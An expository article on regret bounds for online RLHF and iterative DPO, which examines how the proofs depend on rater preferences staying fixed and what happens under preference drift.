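# The fixed-preference assumption in regret guarantees for online RLHF

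## What does a regret guarantee for online RLHF promise?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of which of two responses is better. In online RLHF, the current model writes the responses, people compare them, and developers update the model on those comparisons before it writes more. Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so theorists have tried to prove how few are enough. Most of their results are regret bounds or sample complexities. A regret bound limits the total loss a learner accumulates while learning. A sample complexity is a number of comparisons that suffices to reach a chosen accuracy.

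Nearly all of these results assume that the chance of raters preferring one response to another stays the same from the first comparison to the last. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe earlier theory as assuming feedback from "a single ground-truth objective with a stationary noise model". Real raters' preferences may change over time, and algorithms that allow for this exist for simpler choice problems, but the standard guarantees for online RLHF don't cover it.

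### The training loop and its model of the rater

In this theory a language model is a policy, a rule π that gives each response a to a prompt x a probability π(a|x). Training starts from an initial policy π₀, usually a model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the loop that follows:

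1. The developers draw a batch of prompts from a fixed distribution.
2. For each prompt they sample two responses, one from the policy in training and one from a second policy.
3. A rater picks the better response of each pair.
4. The developers add the verdicts to all the earlier ones, compute a new pair of policies from the whole collection, and start the next round.

The second policy is for exploration. In the version of Xiong and colleagues' method that needs no good starting dataset, it favours responses whose comparison with the main policy's responses is most uncertain given the data so far. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler loop with one comparison per round, in which both responses come from the same policy.

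The loop takes time, so the last comparison in a collection can come long after the first. Xiong and colleagues note that developers at Anthropic and Meta typically repeated the loop weekly, and that Meta's Llama 2 project gathered about 1.4 million comparisons this way, on top of 1.5 million from open-source datasets.

A proof needs a mathematical model of the rater, usually a preference oracle. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) defines this oracle as a function P that takes a prompt and two responses and returns a probability. When the learner submits the prompt x with responses a and b, the oracle answers "a is better" with probability P(x, a, b) and "b is better" otherwise.

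An oracle of this kind can give different answers to the same query. If P(x, a, b) = 0.7, ten identical queries produce on average seven votes for a and three for b. The oracle can also represent a group of raters. If each comparison goes to a randomly chosen rater, P(x, a, b) is the share of raters who would choose a, adjusted for their individual noise. A fixed oracle is therefore compatible with disagreement among raters, but a change in who the raters are can change the probabilities even if no single person has changed their mind.

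Most of the theory restricts P further by means of the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns each response a reward score r(x, a) and makes the probability depend only on the difference:

P(x, a, b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores are each preferred with probability 0.5. A response whose score is higher by 1 is preferred with probability 0.73, and one whose score is higher by 2 with probability 0.88. Since every response has a single score, preferences under this model cannot form a cycle. If a usually beats b and b usually beats c, then a usually beats c.

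A general preference function replaces the scores with any table of win probabilities that satisfies P(x, a, b) + P(x, b, a) = 1. Preferences can then be circular, which happens easily in groups. Suppose one third of raters rank three responses a, b, c, another third rank them b, c, a, and the rest rank them c, a, b. A randomly chosen rater prefers a to b with probability 2/3, b to c with probability 2/3, and c to a with probability 2/3. No assignment of scores can reproduce this cycle. Ye and colleagues give such population-level preferences as a main reason for going beyond Bradley-Terry.

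### The missing time index

Both formulas lack something. In the set-up of Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, the verdict in round t follows

yₜ ~ Bernoulli(P*(xₜ, aₜ, bₜ)),

which means that yₜ equals 1 with the probability in brackets and 0 otherwise. The prompt, the two responses and the verdict all have a subscript t. The preference function P* has none, and the same function produces verdict number 1 and verdict number 1,000,000. The Bradley-Terry version has the same gap, since the reward r(x, a) depends on the prompt and the response alone.

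Putting the index in is easy on paper. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, write the reward as r(x, a, t), so that the chance of preferring a to b becomes σ(r(x, a, t) − r(x, b, t)). For a finite list of K options and no prompts, Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, use a separate table of win probabilities Pₜ for every round. (A dueling bandit is a learning problem in which each round the learner picks two options and sees only which one won.)

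Indexing the oracle by round, as Pₜ, makes it harder to learn from the data. Under a fixed oracle, a hundred verdicts on the same pair are like a hundred tosses of one biased coin, and their average estimates the bias to within about 0.05. If every round has its own Pₜ, the learner sees one toss of each of a hundred coins. Unless something limits how much the coins differ, the first 99 tosses may be useless for predicting the last.

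The theory allows the questions put to raters to change, as long as the answer to any given question keeps the same probability. The policy improves from round to round, so raters see different responses in week ten than in week one, and the proofs for online RLHF account for this. The missing index rules out preference drift, in which the probabilities themselves change.

### The objective

Regret is a shortfall, so it needs a measure of how good a policy is. In RLHF that measure is almost always a reward minus a penalty for straying from the initial model:

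J(π) = average over prompts of { average reward r(x, a) of the responses a that π writes − β · KL(π, π₀ | x) }.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)) over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. The number β sets how heavily this difference is penalised. Xiong and colleagues justify the penalty on practical grounds, arguing that a policy that only maximises a learned reward tends to exploit errors in that reward and loses the variety of the original model.

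The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's probability under π₀ by exp(r(x, a)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If π₀ writes two responses equally often, and one has reward 1 and the other reward 0, the best policy at β = 1 writes the better response 73% of the time. At β = 0.1, the value in the experiments of Xiong and colleagues, that rises to more than 99.99%. A strong penalty (large β) therefore keeps the best policy close to π₀, which also makes it easier to learn.

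With a general preference function there is no reward to average, and a policy's quality depends on its opponent. Ye and colleagues define the value of a contest between two policies as

J(π, π′) = chance that π's response beats π′'s − β · KL(π, π₀) + β · KL(π′, π₀),

averaged over prompts. One player chooses π to raise this number and the other chooses π′ to lower it. The solution is a Nash policy, also known as a von Neumann winner, which no opponent can push below the value of one half. In the circular example above, with no KL penalty, it writes each of the three responses a third of the time. A policy is within ε of the Nash policy if its value against its worst opponent is at least 1/2 − ε.

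### What a payer gets for the labels

Write π* for the best policy and πₜ for the policy in training at round t. The regret after T comparisons is

Regret(T) = Σₜ { J(π*) − J(πₜ) }.

For general preferences, each term in the regret sum becomes the gap between one half and the value of πₜ against its strongest opponent. Wang and colleagues include only the policy in training in this sum, so the exploring policy can produce poor responses without adding to the regret.

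Regret never decreases, so its size alone is uninformative. The rate at which it grows matters more. Dividing regret by T gives the average error per comparison, which the table shows with all constants set to 1.

| Growth of regret | Total at T = 10,000 | Average error | Total at T = 1,000,000 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √T | 100 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| log T | 9.2 | 0.0009 | 13.8 | 0.000014 |
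| In proportion to T (here T/4) | 2,500 | 0.25 | 250,000 | 0.25 |

Under √T regret, collecting a hundred times as many labels cuts average error tenfold. An average error of 0.01 is already hard to notice, since a response whose reward is 0.01 below another's still wins 49.75% of comparisons under Bradley-Terry. Under log T regret, the learner stops making large mistakes early and adds almost no regret after that. Regret proportional to T means that the labels have produced no lasting improvement.

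All the favourable rates appear in the literature. Chen and colleagues give a √T regret bound for online RLHF with rewards that are linear in d features. Wang and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than a power of log T, and their simplest algorithm has its best guarantees when the KL penalty is strong. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) contains a bound that, under further conditions, does not grow with T.

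Someone who wants a good final model and does not mind how policies perform during training will care more about sample complexity. Chen and colleagues show how to get a sample complexity bound from a regret bound. If the algorithm runs for T rounds and one of its T policies is picked at random, the expected shortfall of that policy is Regret(T)/T. If regret is at most C√T, the expected shortfall is at most C/√T, so bringing it down to ε takes C²/ε² comparisons, which is the source of the familiar 1/ε². With C = 1, a shortfall of 0.01 takes 10,000 comparisons and a shortfall of 0.001 takes a million. If regret were log T, these would take only about 650 and 9,100 comparisons.

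A bound on the expected shortfall is weaker than a bound on the shortfall of the policy picked. If the expected shortfall is 0.01, Markov's inequality guarantees only that the picked policy's shortfall is below 0.1 with probability at least 90%. Xiong and colleagues avoid picking at random. Their theorem guarantees that at least one policy in the run is within ε of the best, and the developers find it with a validation set.

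The constants matter as much as the rates. The guarantee from Xiong and colleagues requires about d²/(κ²ε²) comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, where κ is the smallest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve over the range that the model allows. Where the curve is flat, each comparison gives little information. A response with a reward lead of 5 wins 99.3% of the time and one with a lead of 6 wins 99.8%, so telling these leads apart takes many comparisons. With κ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 250,000 comparisons for d = 10 and 25 million for d = 100.

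The √T theorem in Chen and colleagues' monograph has a larger constant. It multiplies √T by exp(2R + R/β), where R bounds the size of the reward weights. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 163,000, and the bound on average error does not drop below 1 until T passes 26 billion, even with every other factor set to 1. The algorithm may do far better in practice. Such a theorem is useful for understanding how error shrinks with more labels, but not for setting a labeling budget.

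### Static and dynamic regret

The formula for regret subtracts J(πₜ) from J(π*), and J, like P*, has no time index. If preferences change, each round has its own objective Jₜ and its own best policy, and there are two possible formulas for regret instead of one.

Static regret compares the learner with the best single policy for the whole run. It is the largest value of Σₜ { Jₜ(π) − Jₜ(πₜ) } over all fixed policies π. Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best policy in each round. It is Σₜ { Jₜ(πₜ*) − Jₜ(πₜ) }, where πₜ* is the best policy under Jₜ. Under a fixed oracle, the best policy is the same in every round and the two sums are equal, which is why papers on online RLHF can use "regret" without specifying which kind.

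*ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022), a study of dueling bandits with changing preferences, shows how much the two can differ. In an example with two options, option 1 always beats option 2 in the first half of the run and loses to it in the second. The loss from playing an option is the probability that the benchmark beats it, minus 1/2, so playing only the losing option in a round gives a loss of 1/2 when the benchmark is the winner.

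A learner that plays option 1 in every round has zero static regret. It matches the fixed benchmark "always option 1", and against "always option 2" it gains T/4 in the first half and loses the same amount in the second. But throughout the second half, people reject option 1 every time. Against a benchmark that switches to option 2 at the right moment, the learner loses 1/2 in each of the last T/2 rounds, so its dynamic regret is T/4. This is 2,500 at T = 10,000 and 250,000 at T = 1,000,000, an average of 0.25 per comparison that more labels do not reduce.

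Static regret can also be kept low however preferences change. Saha and Gupta prove a static bound of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, for any sequence of preference tables, even one chosen by an adversary. A √T guarantee can therefore still hold when preferences drift, but lose most of its value to a payer who wants a model that suits people now.

Changing preferences are a bigger problem for sample complexity, because "within ε of the best policy" has no clear meaning without a date. A regret bound also no longer converts into a sample complexity bound. If preferences change halfway through the run, a learner that switches from option 1 to option 2 at exactly the right round has zero dynamic regret. But half of its policies play option 1, so a policy picked at random from the run is wrong about present preferences half the time. The averaging argument works only if all T shortfalls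 are measured against the same objective.

### Two measures of drift

Dynamic regret is the more demanding standard, and no learner can meet it without some limit on drift. Suppose a fair coin decides before each round which of the two options wins. A learner that picks the same option twice loses 1/2 half the time, while one that picks both options always loses 1/4. Every strategy therefore loses 1/4 per round on average, so dynamic regret grows in proportion to T. Kleine Buening and Saha conclude more generally that any useful bound must depend on how much the preferences change.

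Saha and Gupta use two measures. The number of switches counts the rounds at which anything changes:

S = number of rounds t from 2 to T with Pₜ ≠ Pₜ₋₁.

The total variation adds up the sizes of the changes, taking in each round the pair of options whose probability moved most:

V = Σₜ max over pairs (a, b) of |Pₜ(a, b) − Pₜ₋₁(a, b)|.

In the two-option example, the chance that option 1 wins drops from 1 to 0 in a single step. A gradual change of the same total size would lower the chance from 1 to 0 in equal steps of 1/(T − 1) over the whole run.

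| Course of preferences | S | V | Dynamic regret of always playing option 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reversal, halfway | 1 | 1 | T/4 |
| Even slide over the whole run | T − 1 | 1 | about T/8 |

At T = 10,000 the slide has S = 9,999, although it harms the learner that never changes half as much as the full reversal does. A guarantee in terms of S is therefore nearly useless for gradual drift, where V is the natural measure. For a few abrupt changes S is simpler, but it ignores their size. A fall from 0.7 to 0.3 has S = 1, like the full reversal, but its V is only 0.4. V also counts movement in both directions, so if the probability later climbs back to 0.7, V doubles to 0.8 even though preferences have ended where they began.

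Both measures can exaggerate the difficulty. Kleine Buening and Saha give an example with three options in which option 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time in every round, while options 2 and 3 take turns beating each other with certainty. The table changes by the largest possible amount each round, so S and V both equal T − 1. But option 1 is always the best, so a learner that has found it can ignore these changes.

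The same problem would be severe in RLHF, where the table covers every prompt and every pair of responses. If V takes the largest change over all prompts, one question whose right answer flips after an election adds 1 to V, even if raters' preferences on every other prompt stay the same.

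## Where do the proofs for online RLHF and iterative DPO need a fixed reward?

Three steps in the proof for the online algorithm of Xiong and colleagues fail if the reward changes. Later methods explore differently, but their proofs reuse most of the same argument, including the parts that rely on a fixed reward.

The algorithm assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a reward that is linear in d features. A known function φ turns each prompt and response into a list of d numbers, for example the activations in a network's last layer. The reward is a weighted sum of them:

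r(x, a) = ⟨θ*, φ(x, a)⟩.

The learner is given φ and has to find the weights θ*, which have no time index. The length of θ* is at most B, so κ, the smallest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve, is 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)).

### One round of the algorithm

In each round the learner first fits a single reward to all comparisons so far. Write zₛ for the features of the winning response in comparison s minus those of the losing one. The fitted weights θₜ maximise the log-likelihood

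ℓ(θ) = Σₛ log σ(⟨θ, zₛ⟩),

which has one term for every past comparison. The learner then computes the policy that would be best if θₜ were correct. This main policy does no exploring.

Exploration is the job of a second policy. To choose it, the learner keeps a matrix of the feature differences that raters have already judged,

Mₜ = λI + Σₛ zₛzₛᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ a positive constant. The uncertainty about a new feature difference z is then

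Uₜ(z) = √(zᵀ Mₜ⁻¹ z).

This number is small if many past comparisons tested similar differences. The learner chooses the second policy so that its responses differ from the main policy's in the most uncertain way, provided that its KL divergence from the main policy, times β, does not exceed its uncertainty times a constant w. This limit lets the learner move away from the main policy only as far as the expected information justifies. Raters then compare m pairs, with one response from each policy, and the next round begins.

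Direct preference optimization (DPO) merges the fit and the policy computation into one. If π is the best policy for a reward r, then r(x, a) equals β log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Substituting this expression into the log-likelihood gives a loss in terms of the policy alone:

−Σₛ log σ( β log(π(winner)/π₀(winner)) − β log(π(loser)/π₀(loser)) ).

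In the ideal case, minimising the DPO loss gives the same policy as fitting a reward and then optimising against it. Iterative DPO repeats the minimisation each round on all comparisons collected so far, so it pools old and new verdicts in the same way. The theory covers the version that keeps π₀ as the reference policy throughout. Some developers use the previous round's policy instead, and Xiong and colleagues point out that the penalty then limits how far the policy moves each round but hardly limits its total distance from π₀.

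### Regret and sample size

Xiong and colleagues prove their regret bound for batches of one comparison. With high probability, and up to constants and logarithmic factors,

Regret(T) ≤ (d/κ)·√T − β Σₜ KL(π*, πₜ).

The subtracted term can only help, and this analysis makes no further use of it. Later analyses use the KL penalty to reach logarithmic regret. The average regret of the two policies has a bound of the same √T order, because the KL limit keeps the second policy from moving too far.

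Dividing this by T gives the sample size of about d²/(κ²ε²). The theorem for large batches instead sets the batch size to m = d/(κ²ε²) and chooses the number of batches N so that N ≥ d log N, which gives the same sample size. At least one round then produces a policy within ε of the best.

### Three steps that need one reward parameter

The proof begins by rewriting the shortfall of a single round. Let φ(π) stand for the average features of the responses that π writes. Then, averaged over prompts,

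J(π*) − J(πₜ) = ⟨θₜ − θ*, φ(πₜ) − φ(π*)⟩ − β·KL(π*, πₜ).

Errors in θₜ therefore matter only if they affect the comparison between the current policy and the best one. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality splits the first term into a product of two factors:

‖θₜ − θ*‖ · Uₜ(φ(πₜ) − φ(π*)).

The first factor measures the fit's error on comparisons raters have already made, using the norm ‖v‖ = √(vᵀMₜv). The second measures how little information those comparisons provide about the difference between πₜ and π*.

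The proof bounds the first factor using the pooled likelihood. By a standard lemma, this factor is below a constant multiple of √((d + log(1/δ))/κ² + λB²) with probability at least 1 − δ. The norm sums errors over all n comparisons, but the bound does not grow with n, so the error on a typical comparison must shrink as n grows. The lemma holds because each verdict, scored as 1 or 0, differs from its probability under θ* by an amount that averages zero. These deviations largely cancel, so their sum grows only like √n. If each comparison s came from its own parameter θₛ, each deviation would also contain a bias, and biases in the same direction would add up in proportion to n.

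Suppose raters compare the same pair of responses 2,000 times, preferring the first response with probability 0.7 in the first 1,000 comparisons and 0.3 in the rest. The pooled fit puts the reward difference near 0, while the current difference is ln(0.3/0.7), or −0.85. In the lemma's norm, this error is about 0.85 × √2,000 = 38. With 200,000 comparisons split the same way, the error would be 380 but the lemma's limit would be the same, so more data would increase the learner's confidence in a wrong estimate. The log-likelihood is a sum over comparisons, so their order does not affect the fit.

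The second factor contains π*, which the learner doesn't know, so the proof uses a confidence set of all policies that satisfy the KL limit on the second policy. Xiong and colleagues show that, with high probability, this set contains π* in every round. Since the second policy is the most uncertain member of the set, the uncertainty about π* is at most the uncertainty about the second policy, which the learner can calculate and the next comparisons reduce.

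This argument depends on the same lemma as before, applied to all rounds at once. If preferences change, the policy that is best now may lie outside the set. The second policy then explores among candidates that exclude the best one, and its uncertainty no longer bounds the learner's error.

The third step that needs a fixed reward is the choice of benchmark. The proof sums the shortfalls of all rounds against a single π*, with the same θ* in each. The batch theorem relies on this even more heavily, because its proof uses an averaging argument to find one good round. Under drift, a policy that was good in week 5 may not be good in week 36, but a validation set labelled in week 5 would still select it.

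### Why old comparisons count as lasting information

The √T rate comes from adding up the uncertainties over the whole run. The tool for this is the elliptical potential lemma. For feature differences of length at most 1, in any order,

Σₜ min{1, Uₜ(zₜ)²} ≤ 2d log(1 + T/(dλ)).

In the simplest case, every comparison tests exactly one of the d features. After n tests of a feature, its squared uncertainty is 1/(λ + n). With λ = 1, successive tests have squared uncertainties of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows only like log n. If a million comparisons are spread evenly over ten features, each feature contributes about 12.1, for a total of about 121, or an average of 0.00012 per comparison.

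The same principle applies to real comparisons, which mix features. The weights compatible with the data form an ellipsoid, and each comparison flattens it in the direction tested. Further comparisons in a direction that is already flat add little information. The lemma caps the total for a million comparisons at about 230, whatever mixture the learner chooses. A related lemma in the paper limits how often the uncertainty can exceed a given level. For ten features and λ = 1, it can exceed 0.1 at most about 14,000 times, however long the run. Applying Cauchy-Schwarz again, over the T rounds, converts the bound on the total, which grows like d log T, into a bound on the sum of uncertainties that grows like √(dT log T).

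The lemma describes only the questions put to raters, not their verdicts or θ*, so it stays true when their preferences change. But the pooled likelihood then no longer guarantees that low uncertainty means low error.

Each comparison also adds a term to the matrix Mₜ that stays for the rest of the run, so a verdict from week 1 reduces uncertainty in week 36 as much as one from week 35. A feature that raters tested 100,000 times in the first month has a squared uncertainty of about 0.00001 from then on. The second policy therefore has almost no incentive to test it again, even if raters' opinions on it have reversed. If comparisons instead expired after a fixed number of rounds, the learner would have to keep relearning every feature, and the total would grow in proportion to T rather than √T.

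### The schedule in weeks

The batch theorem gives an explicit schedule, from which we can calculate how long the oracle would have to stay fixed. For d = 10, ε = 0.1 and B = 1, κ is about 0.197. Leaving out constants, each batch needs 10/(0.197² × 0.1²), or about 26,000 comparisons. The number of batches must satisfy N ≥ 10 log N, which holds at N = 1 and from N = 36 onwards, but the proof does not work with a single batch. The whole run therefore takes 36 batches and about 930,000 comparisons. This is more than the estimate of about 260,000 from d²/(κ²ε²) because the schedule includes a logarithmic factor of 3.6.

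At one batch a week, roughly the pace that Anthropic and Meta have used, the run lasts a little over eight months. The theorem applies only if the same θ* generates every preference label during that time. The schedules for other settings are as follows.

| Features d | Target error ε | Bound B | Comparisons per batch | Batches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 26,000 | 36 | 930,000 |
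| 10 | 0.05 | 1 | 103,000 | 36 | 3.7 million |
| 10 | 0.1 | 2 | 91,000 | 36 | 3.3 million |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 259,000 | 648 | 168 million |

The number of batches depends only on d, so a stricter target just makes each batch larger. A developer who can hire more raters could therefore still finish in eight months. If capacity is fixed at 26,000 comparisons a week, halving ε would lengthen the run to 144 weeks, almost three years. With 100 features and a batch every week, the oracle would have to stay fixed for more than twelve years.

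The theorem allows a developer to run 36 batches in 36 days, which would leave less time for opinions to change. But hiring many raters quickly could also change who the raters are, and that would change the oracle.

When training starts from existing data, the reward must also have been fixed while that data was collected. Xiong and colleagues analyse a variant for developers who already have a varied dataset. It drops the exploring policy and draws the second response from a reference policy, usually π₀. The old comparisons enter the same likelihood and the same matrix as the new ones, so the theorem for this variant assumes the old and new raters share one θ*. Meta kept its 1.5 million open-source comparisons in the training mixture throughout the Llama 2 project. For the theorem to cover such a project, the people who labelled those datasets would need the same preferences as Meta's own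 raters.

### Experiments with a frozen rater

Xiong and colleagues tested their method with a reward model in place of human raters. UltraRM-13B, which was trained on several preference datasets, labelled the response pairs in every round. Its weights never changed, so the same reward function produced the labels throughout.

The main experiment trained a language model with 3 billion parameters for three rounds, starting with 25,000 comparisons and adding 52,000 online. Each round restarted from the initial model and ran DPO on all the data so far. The baseline was ordinary DPO on 77,000 comparisons from a fixed dataset. Scored by UltraRM-13B, the online model averaged a reward of 2.67 against the baseline's 2.15 and won 67% of direct comparisons. GPT-4, as a second judge on 100 prompts, chose the online model 42 times and the baseline 13 times, with 45 ties.

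The result is good evidence that fresh comparisons help when the rater is stable. It couldn't show any harm from pooling old and new comparisons, because the same fixed model labeled them all. That model also supplied the main score. A test of the assumption would need a rater whose preferences change between rounds and an evaluation against the rater's latest preferences.

The experiment also did not use the theorem's exploring policy, since it took the second response from the initial model. Computing the uncertainty Uₜ for a full neural network is an open problem, so developers use substitutes. In a larger experiment, Xiong and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt and used a reward function to pick the best. This method produces varied pairs, but the proof does not cover it.

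### Later optimistic methods

Much of the later work is on exploration methods that are easier to compute. These methods share the principle of optimism, which means acting as if the reward were as favourable as the data allow. The learner then either does well or soon gets comparisons that correct its guess.

Value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), the method used in the loop and the √T theorem in Chen and colleagues' monograph, builds optimism into the reward fit by adding a bonus to the log-likelihood. Among rewards that explain the data about equally well, the bonus favours the one whose best policy has the highest value. Adding a constant to all rewards would raise this value without changing any preference probability, so VPO measures the value relative to a fixed calibration policy, which cancels the constant. Like DPO, VPO can optimize the policy directly, and it needs no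 separate uncertainty estimate. A drawback is the factor exp(2R + R/β) in its regret bound, where R bounds the rewards.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) discusses two related methods, XPO and SELM, which can be seen as using the reference policy for calibration and comparing its responses with those of the current policy. According to Li and Yan, the regret bounds for all three methods scale as √T, with factors that grow exponentially in quantities such as R/β.

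Count-based exploration gives a bonus to responses that are rare in the data. In *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start from a linear reward and a confidence set around one fixed θ*, and obtain a regret bound of the same order as that of Xiong and colleagues. For a finite list of prompts and responses, they replace the uncertainty with 1/√(n + λ), where n is the number of times a response has appeared. Long responses almost never repeat word for word, so a small network estimates the counts. Their training method adds this bonus to the DPO loss.

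A count is the simplest form of lasting information. With λ = 1, a response that has appeared 99 times has a bonus of 0.1, whether raters saw it yesterday or last year. Even under a fixed oracle, counting each response separately loses track of which responses were compared with each other. If raters have compared two responses with each other a thousand times, both have high counts, but nobody may know how either compares with a third.

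Thompson sampling replaces optimism with randomness. In each round the learner draws a guess at the truth from its current beliefs and acts on it. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, apply the idea to tasks with several steps and prove √T regret. The other factors in their bound depend on the number of steps and the complexity of the class of value functions. Their learner's beliefs after t comparisons are

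p(f | data) ∝ p₀(f) × Πₛ P(verdict s | f),

where p₀ is the prior over value functions f. The product runs over all past comparisons and, like the log-likelihood, ignores their order. Feng and Fu do allow the true f to be random. But in their regret formula chance draws it once, before the first comparison, and it then applies to the whole run.

| Method | How it explores | Regret, without logarithms | What must stay fixed |
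|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Second policy where the fit is uncertain | (d/κ)·√T | The weights θ* |
| VPO | Bonus for rewards that promise more than a fixed policy earns | √T, times exp(2R + R/β) | The weights θ* |
| XPO and SELM | Similar bonus, with one response from the reference policy | √T, times exponential factors | The reward function |
| Count-based, Bai and colleagues | Bonus for rare responses | (d/κ)·√T | The weights θ* |
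| Thompson sampling, Feng and Fu | Random draw from current beliefs | √T, times complexity factors | The value function, once drawn |

The methods differ in how they choose responses and in the constants in their bounds. All of these bounds assume that the reward function is the same in every round.

### Linear regret with a fixed oracle

Li and Yan use two small examples, in which the oracle never changes, to show that the exponential factors are not due only to weaknesses in the proofs.

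Their first example, for VPO, has no prompt and three possible responses: a₀ with reward 1, and a₁ and a₂ with reward 0. The initial policy writes each a third of the time, and the calibration policy mostly writes a₀. With probability 4/9, neither of the first two responses is a₀. The data then contain no information about a₀, and the most promising reward that fits them gives a₀ zero and a₁ or a₂ the maximum R, because that maximizes the gain over the calibration policy. The next policy almost never writes a₀. Since both responses come from that policy, raters almost always compare a₁ with a₂, or one of them with itself, and those verdicts don't reduce the uncertainty about a₀.

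Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, the shortfall is at least 1/2 in every round from the second up to round exp(R/β)/2. For R = 1, this period lasts about 11,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and 243 million at β = 0.05. During the period at β = 0.1, VPO produces a₀ less than 0.005% of the time, while the best policy produces it more than 99.99% of the time. Li and Yan note that OpenAI's InstructGPT project found values of β around 0.01 to 0.02 to work best, and at those values the period would be far longer.

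This doesn't contradict VPO's √T theorem, which for R = 1 and β = 0.1 gives no useful guarantee before about 26 billion comparisons. The large constant in the bound also makes the fixed-oracle assumption much more demanding, because preferences would have to stay the same while all those comparisons are collected. At 26,000 comparisons a week, that would take about a million weeks.

Drawing one of the two responses from a fixed reference policy, as XPO and SELM do, does not always fix this, as the second example shows. The reference policy nearly always writes a response with reward 0, and the other two possible responses have rewards R and R − 2. For R = 10, these beat the bad response 99.995% and 99.97% of the time. Raters almost always give the same verdict, so the learner cannot tell which of the two good responses is better. The proven shortfall is smaller here, at least 0.01 with probability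 at least 1/64, and it lasts for up to exp(R)/2 rounds if the reference policy is sufficiently poor.

Both examples are worst cases with three responses, and they don't show that these methods fail on typical language tasks. They also don't apply to the exploring policy of Xiong and colleagues, which targets the uncertainty between the two policies being compared. The bound for that policy has no factor in R/β, although 1/κ grows exponentially with B.

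Li and Yan fix this by comparing the current policy with the previous round's and updating the calibration policy every round. The learner then collects comparisons about the differences that its latest policy change depends on, and it stops using comparisons on poor responses as the policies improve. The regret grows like T^((β+1)/(β+2)), with factors polynomial in R and in the number of responses K. Another factor grows if the reference policy strongly conflicts with raters' preferences, but its effect is mild when β is small.

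The new rate is only slightly slower than √T when the penalty is weak. At a million comparisons, √T is 1,000, while the new rate gives about 1,400 at β = 0.1 and 10,000 at β = 1. Li and Yan conjecture that any method without exponential factors must have a slower rate of this kind. Their theorem covers a finite list of responses with no prompts, and a polynomial in K is still enormous when K is the number of possible texts. The remedy changes which responses raters compare, but the learner still fits one reward to all comparisons since the first round.

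## How do some analyses reach logarithmic regret, and what do they assume?

The √T analysis of Xiong and colleagues does not use the KL term in its bound. Analyses since 2025 have used the KL penalty to obtain regret that grows like log T, or like a small power of log T. They still assume one fixed reward, and a smaller violation of that assumption is enough to break the faster rate.

### Why the penalty makes small errors cheap

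Suppose a learner fits a reward r̂ and adopts the policy π that would be best if r̂ were correct. Its shortfall under the true reward r* has an exact formula, which appears in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*:

J(π*) − J(π) = β · KL(π, π*), averaged over prompts.

The policy changes smoothly with r̂, and π* sits at the top of a smooth hill, where the ground is flat. A short step away from the top costs very little, and a step twice as long costs about four times as much. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, use the resulting bound

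J(π*) − J(π) ≤ (1/β) · average of (r̂(x, a) − r*(x, a))²,

where the average runs over responses from a policy between π and π*.

If π₀ writes two responses equally often, β = 1, and the first response's true reward is 0.1 higher, the best policy writes the first response 52.5% of the time. A learner that estimates this difference as −0.1 is off by 0.2, so it writes the first response 47.5% of the time and loses 0.005. A learner that estimates it as 0 has half the error and a quarter of the loss, 0.00125.

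Without the penalty, the learner would always write the response with the higher estimate. If the better response's true advantage is 0.1, the learner would lose the full 0.1 whether it estimated that advantage as −0.1 or −0.001. Halving the error may therefore not reduce the loss, which can be as large as the error.

This difference changes how fast regret grows. With d features, the squared error after t comparisons is typically about d/t, so over T comparisons the squared errors sum to about d log T. The unsquared errors are about √(d/t) each and sum to about 2√(dT). For d = 10 and a million comparisons, the sums are about 144 and 6,300.

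Part of the gain comes from an easier target. If two responses have rewards 1 and 0 and β = 1, the best regularised policy still chooses the worse one 27% of the time, and this adds nothing to the regularised regret. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* that an algorithm with logarithmic regularised regret may do poorly on ordinary regret, which counts only reward.

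### Logarithmic regret with optimism

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first logarithmic bound for the online problem that does not require the data to cover all responses well from the start. Their learner sees a noisy numerical reward for each response instead of a comparison. The true reward lies between 0 and 1 and belongs to a known list of N candidate functions. In each round the learner

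1. fits a reward to all past observations by least squares,
2. adds a bonus to each response in proportion to the uncertainty about its reward,
3. computes the best regularised policy for the reward plus bonus, and samples one response from it.

With high probability, and up to constants,

Regret(T) ≤ (1/β) · D · log(NT).

Here D is the eluder dimension, the largest possible sum of the squared uncertainties over T rounds. For linear rewards, D is about d log T by the elliptical potential lemma, which is also used in the √T proofs.

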